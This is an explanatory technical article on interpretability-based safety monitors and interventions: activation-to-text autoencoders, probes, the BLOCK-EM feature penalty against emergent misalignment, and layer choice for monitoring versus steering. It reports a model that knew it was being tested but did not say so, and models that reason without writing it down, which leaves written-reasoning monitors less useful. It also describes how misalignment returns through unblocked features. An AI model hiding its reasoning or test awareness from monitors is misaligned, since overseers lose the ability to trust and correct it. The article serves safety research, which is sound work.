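### Monitors that translate activations into text

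A probe detects only what its training labels describe. Translating activations into sentences could reveal problems that nobody had thought to label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model to do this. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

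This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but they became more informative during it. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had information that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, testing and deploying monitors that inspect activations has become more urgent. Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems than before. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6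 Sol's.

For harmful requests, where labelled examples are plentiful, using a probe takes far less compute than generating a text description of each activation. Descriptions could be more useful for checking what a flagged activation contains, including the kind of harm, without a separate probe for every category.

### Blocking features during training

To prevent misbehaviour, a developer has to change the model, not just monitor it. *BLOCK-EM* describes a way to do this while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise cause emergent misalignment. The researchers worked mainly with layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the original model with a copy trained on bad financial advice to find SAE features that had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned copy.

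They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty:

loss = training error + λ · mean of Σ max(0, z_new − z_original)²

Here z is the strength of a selected feature in the new or the original model. The penalty applies only when training pushes a feature above its original strength. For features that misalignment weakens, the two terms swap places. Other changes incur no penalty, so the model can still learn its task.

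| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – |
| 1,000 | 21% | negligible |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% |

An intermediate strength of 13,000 gave a better balance. The researchers used it, with the 20 features from financial advice, while training on six other domains: bad advice about health, law, careers, education and cars, and code with security holes. On average, misalignment fell by 93 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models became 4.14 per cent less likely to perform the task they were trained on.

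Features from financial advice also worked for code, which is evidence that the two domains share features at 63 per cent depth. Penalising random features did not have the same effect. However, the method requires an SAE, a deliberately misaligned copy of the model to find the features, and a second run of the original model at every training step for comparison.

The penalty worked much better at layer 20 than the same kind of penalty did at the final layer. Freezing layers 21 to 32, so that training could change only the layers up to the penalty, lowered misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent and kept incoherence near its normal level. The researchers did not compare many layers, so layer 20 may not be the best choice.

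The protection also wore off gradually when training continued for several more passes through the data, even with strong penalties. Misalignment returned even when the later layers were frozen, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to work around the blocked features. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model, for every token the model wrote, removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was still passing through layer 20 by way of other features. A new search found some of these, and blocking them together with the first 20 features kept misalignment lower. Blocking a few features at one layer therefore stops training from using the features it relies on first, but training can still produce misalignment through others.

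### Why the best layer to read may be the wrong one to change

A probe works well if harmful and harmless prompts have clearly different activations. Steering works well if later layers respond to the change. For a small step of size α along a direction v, the effect on an output y, such as the score for a refusal, is roughly

Δy ≈ α (v · ∂y/∂h)

The gradient ∂y/∂h measures how strongly the rest of the model responds to each entry of the activation. It does not depend on how far apart the two groups of prompts are.

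Suppose that only the second entry of the activation affects refusal, and that harmful and harmless prompts differ on average by (4, 1) at layer 25 and by (0, 1.5) at layer 14. If the spread within each group is the same at both layers, layer 25 is much better for monitoring, because the groups are 4.1 apart there and only 1.5 apart at layer 14. But layer 14 is about four times as effective for steering, because a step of length one along the difference between the groups changes the second entry by 1 at layer 14 and by only 0.24 at layer 25.

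Real models show similar mismatches. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that harm scores in Llama were highest in late layers, but the effect on refusal was largest in the middle layers. In *SafeDepth*, a probe at layer 20 correctly identified 62 of 200 harmful prompts that the model still answered. A monitor at that layer could have stopped these answers, though the model's later layers did not.

How much a change at one layer can achieve also depends on the behaviour. Refusal depends on a fairly narrow band of layers, whereas the weights for producing harmful text are spread over much of the network. Changing a single layer is therefore more promising for refusal than for harmful generation.

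### A selection procedure

A developer should first decide whether they want to detect harmful requests, predict refusal, prevent harmful text or reduce a misaligned disposition, and in which setting. They should also decide how many false alarms reviewers can handle if they are building a monitor, or which behaviour must stay the same if they are planning an intervention.

Next, at each layer, the developer trains a probe on all categories but one, tests it on the category left out, and repeats this for every category. The harmless prompts should match the harmful ones in topic and wording, and the developer should probe attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. The layer with the best average is not always the best choice, as these invented detection rates show.

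| Category left out | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 78% | 95% |
| Malware | 80% | 94% |
| Hate speech | 79% | 93% |
| Privacy violation | 77% | 40% |
| Average | 78.5% | 80.5% |

Layer 20 has the higher average but misses most privacy violations, so layer 12 is safer for a monitor that has to catch unfamiliar kinds of harm. If probes detect one category poorly at every layer, that category needs its own probe. The same sweep would also test the hypothesis that the middle layers hold a general representation of harm. If they do, detection of the missing categories should peak there.

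The final measurement needs new prompts, because the best score among many layers is likely to be partly luck. It also needs many harmless prompts to show that false alarms are rare. If a monitor flags none of n harmless prompts, we can be 95 per cent confident that its false alarm rate is below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.08 per cent takes at least 3,750 harmless prompts. Long conversations and requests that involve tools need separate tests.

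A developer who only wants a monitor needs no further tests, because a signal can be useful even if the model doesn't use it. An intervention also needs a causal test, which involves changing the activations at each candidate layer by the same relative amount, comparing the effect with that of random directions, and checking whether it carries over to categories that weren't used to find the direction. Groups of layers are worth testing too, since several layers may do the same job.

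The last step is to measure side effects at the strength that achieves the desired change. Useful checks include harmless requests on sensitive topics, the coherence of answers and the task for which the developer is training the model. Tests of general knowledge alone would have missed the pruned Llama model's new refusals of harmless financial questions. If training continues, the developer has to repeat both the causal test and these checks, because the model may have learned another way to produce the same behaviour.
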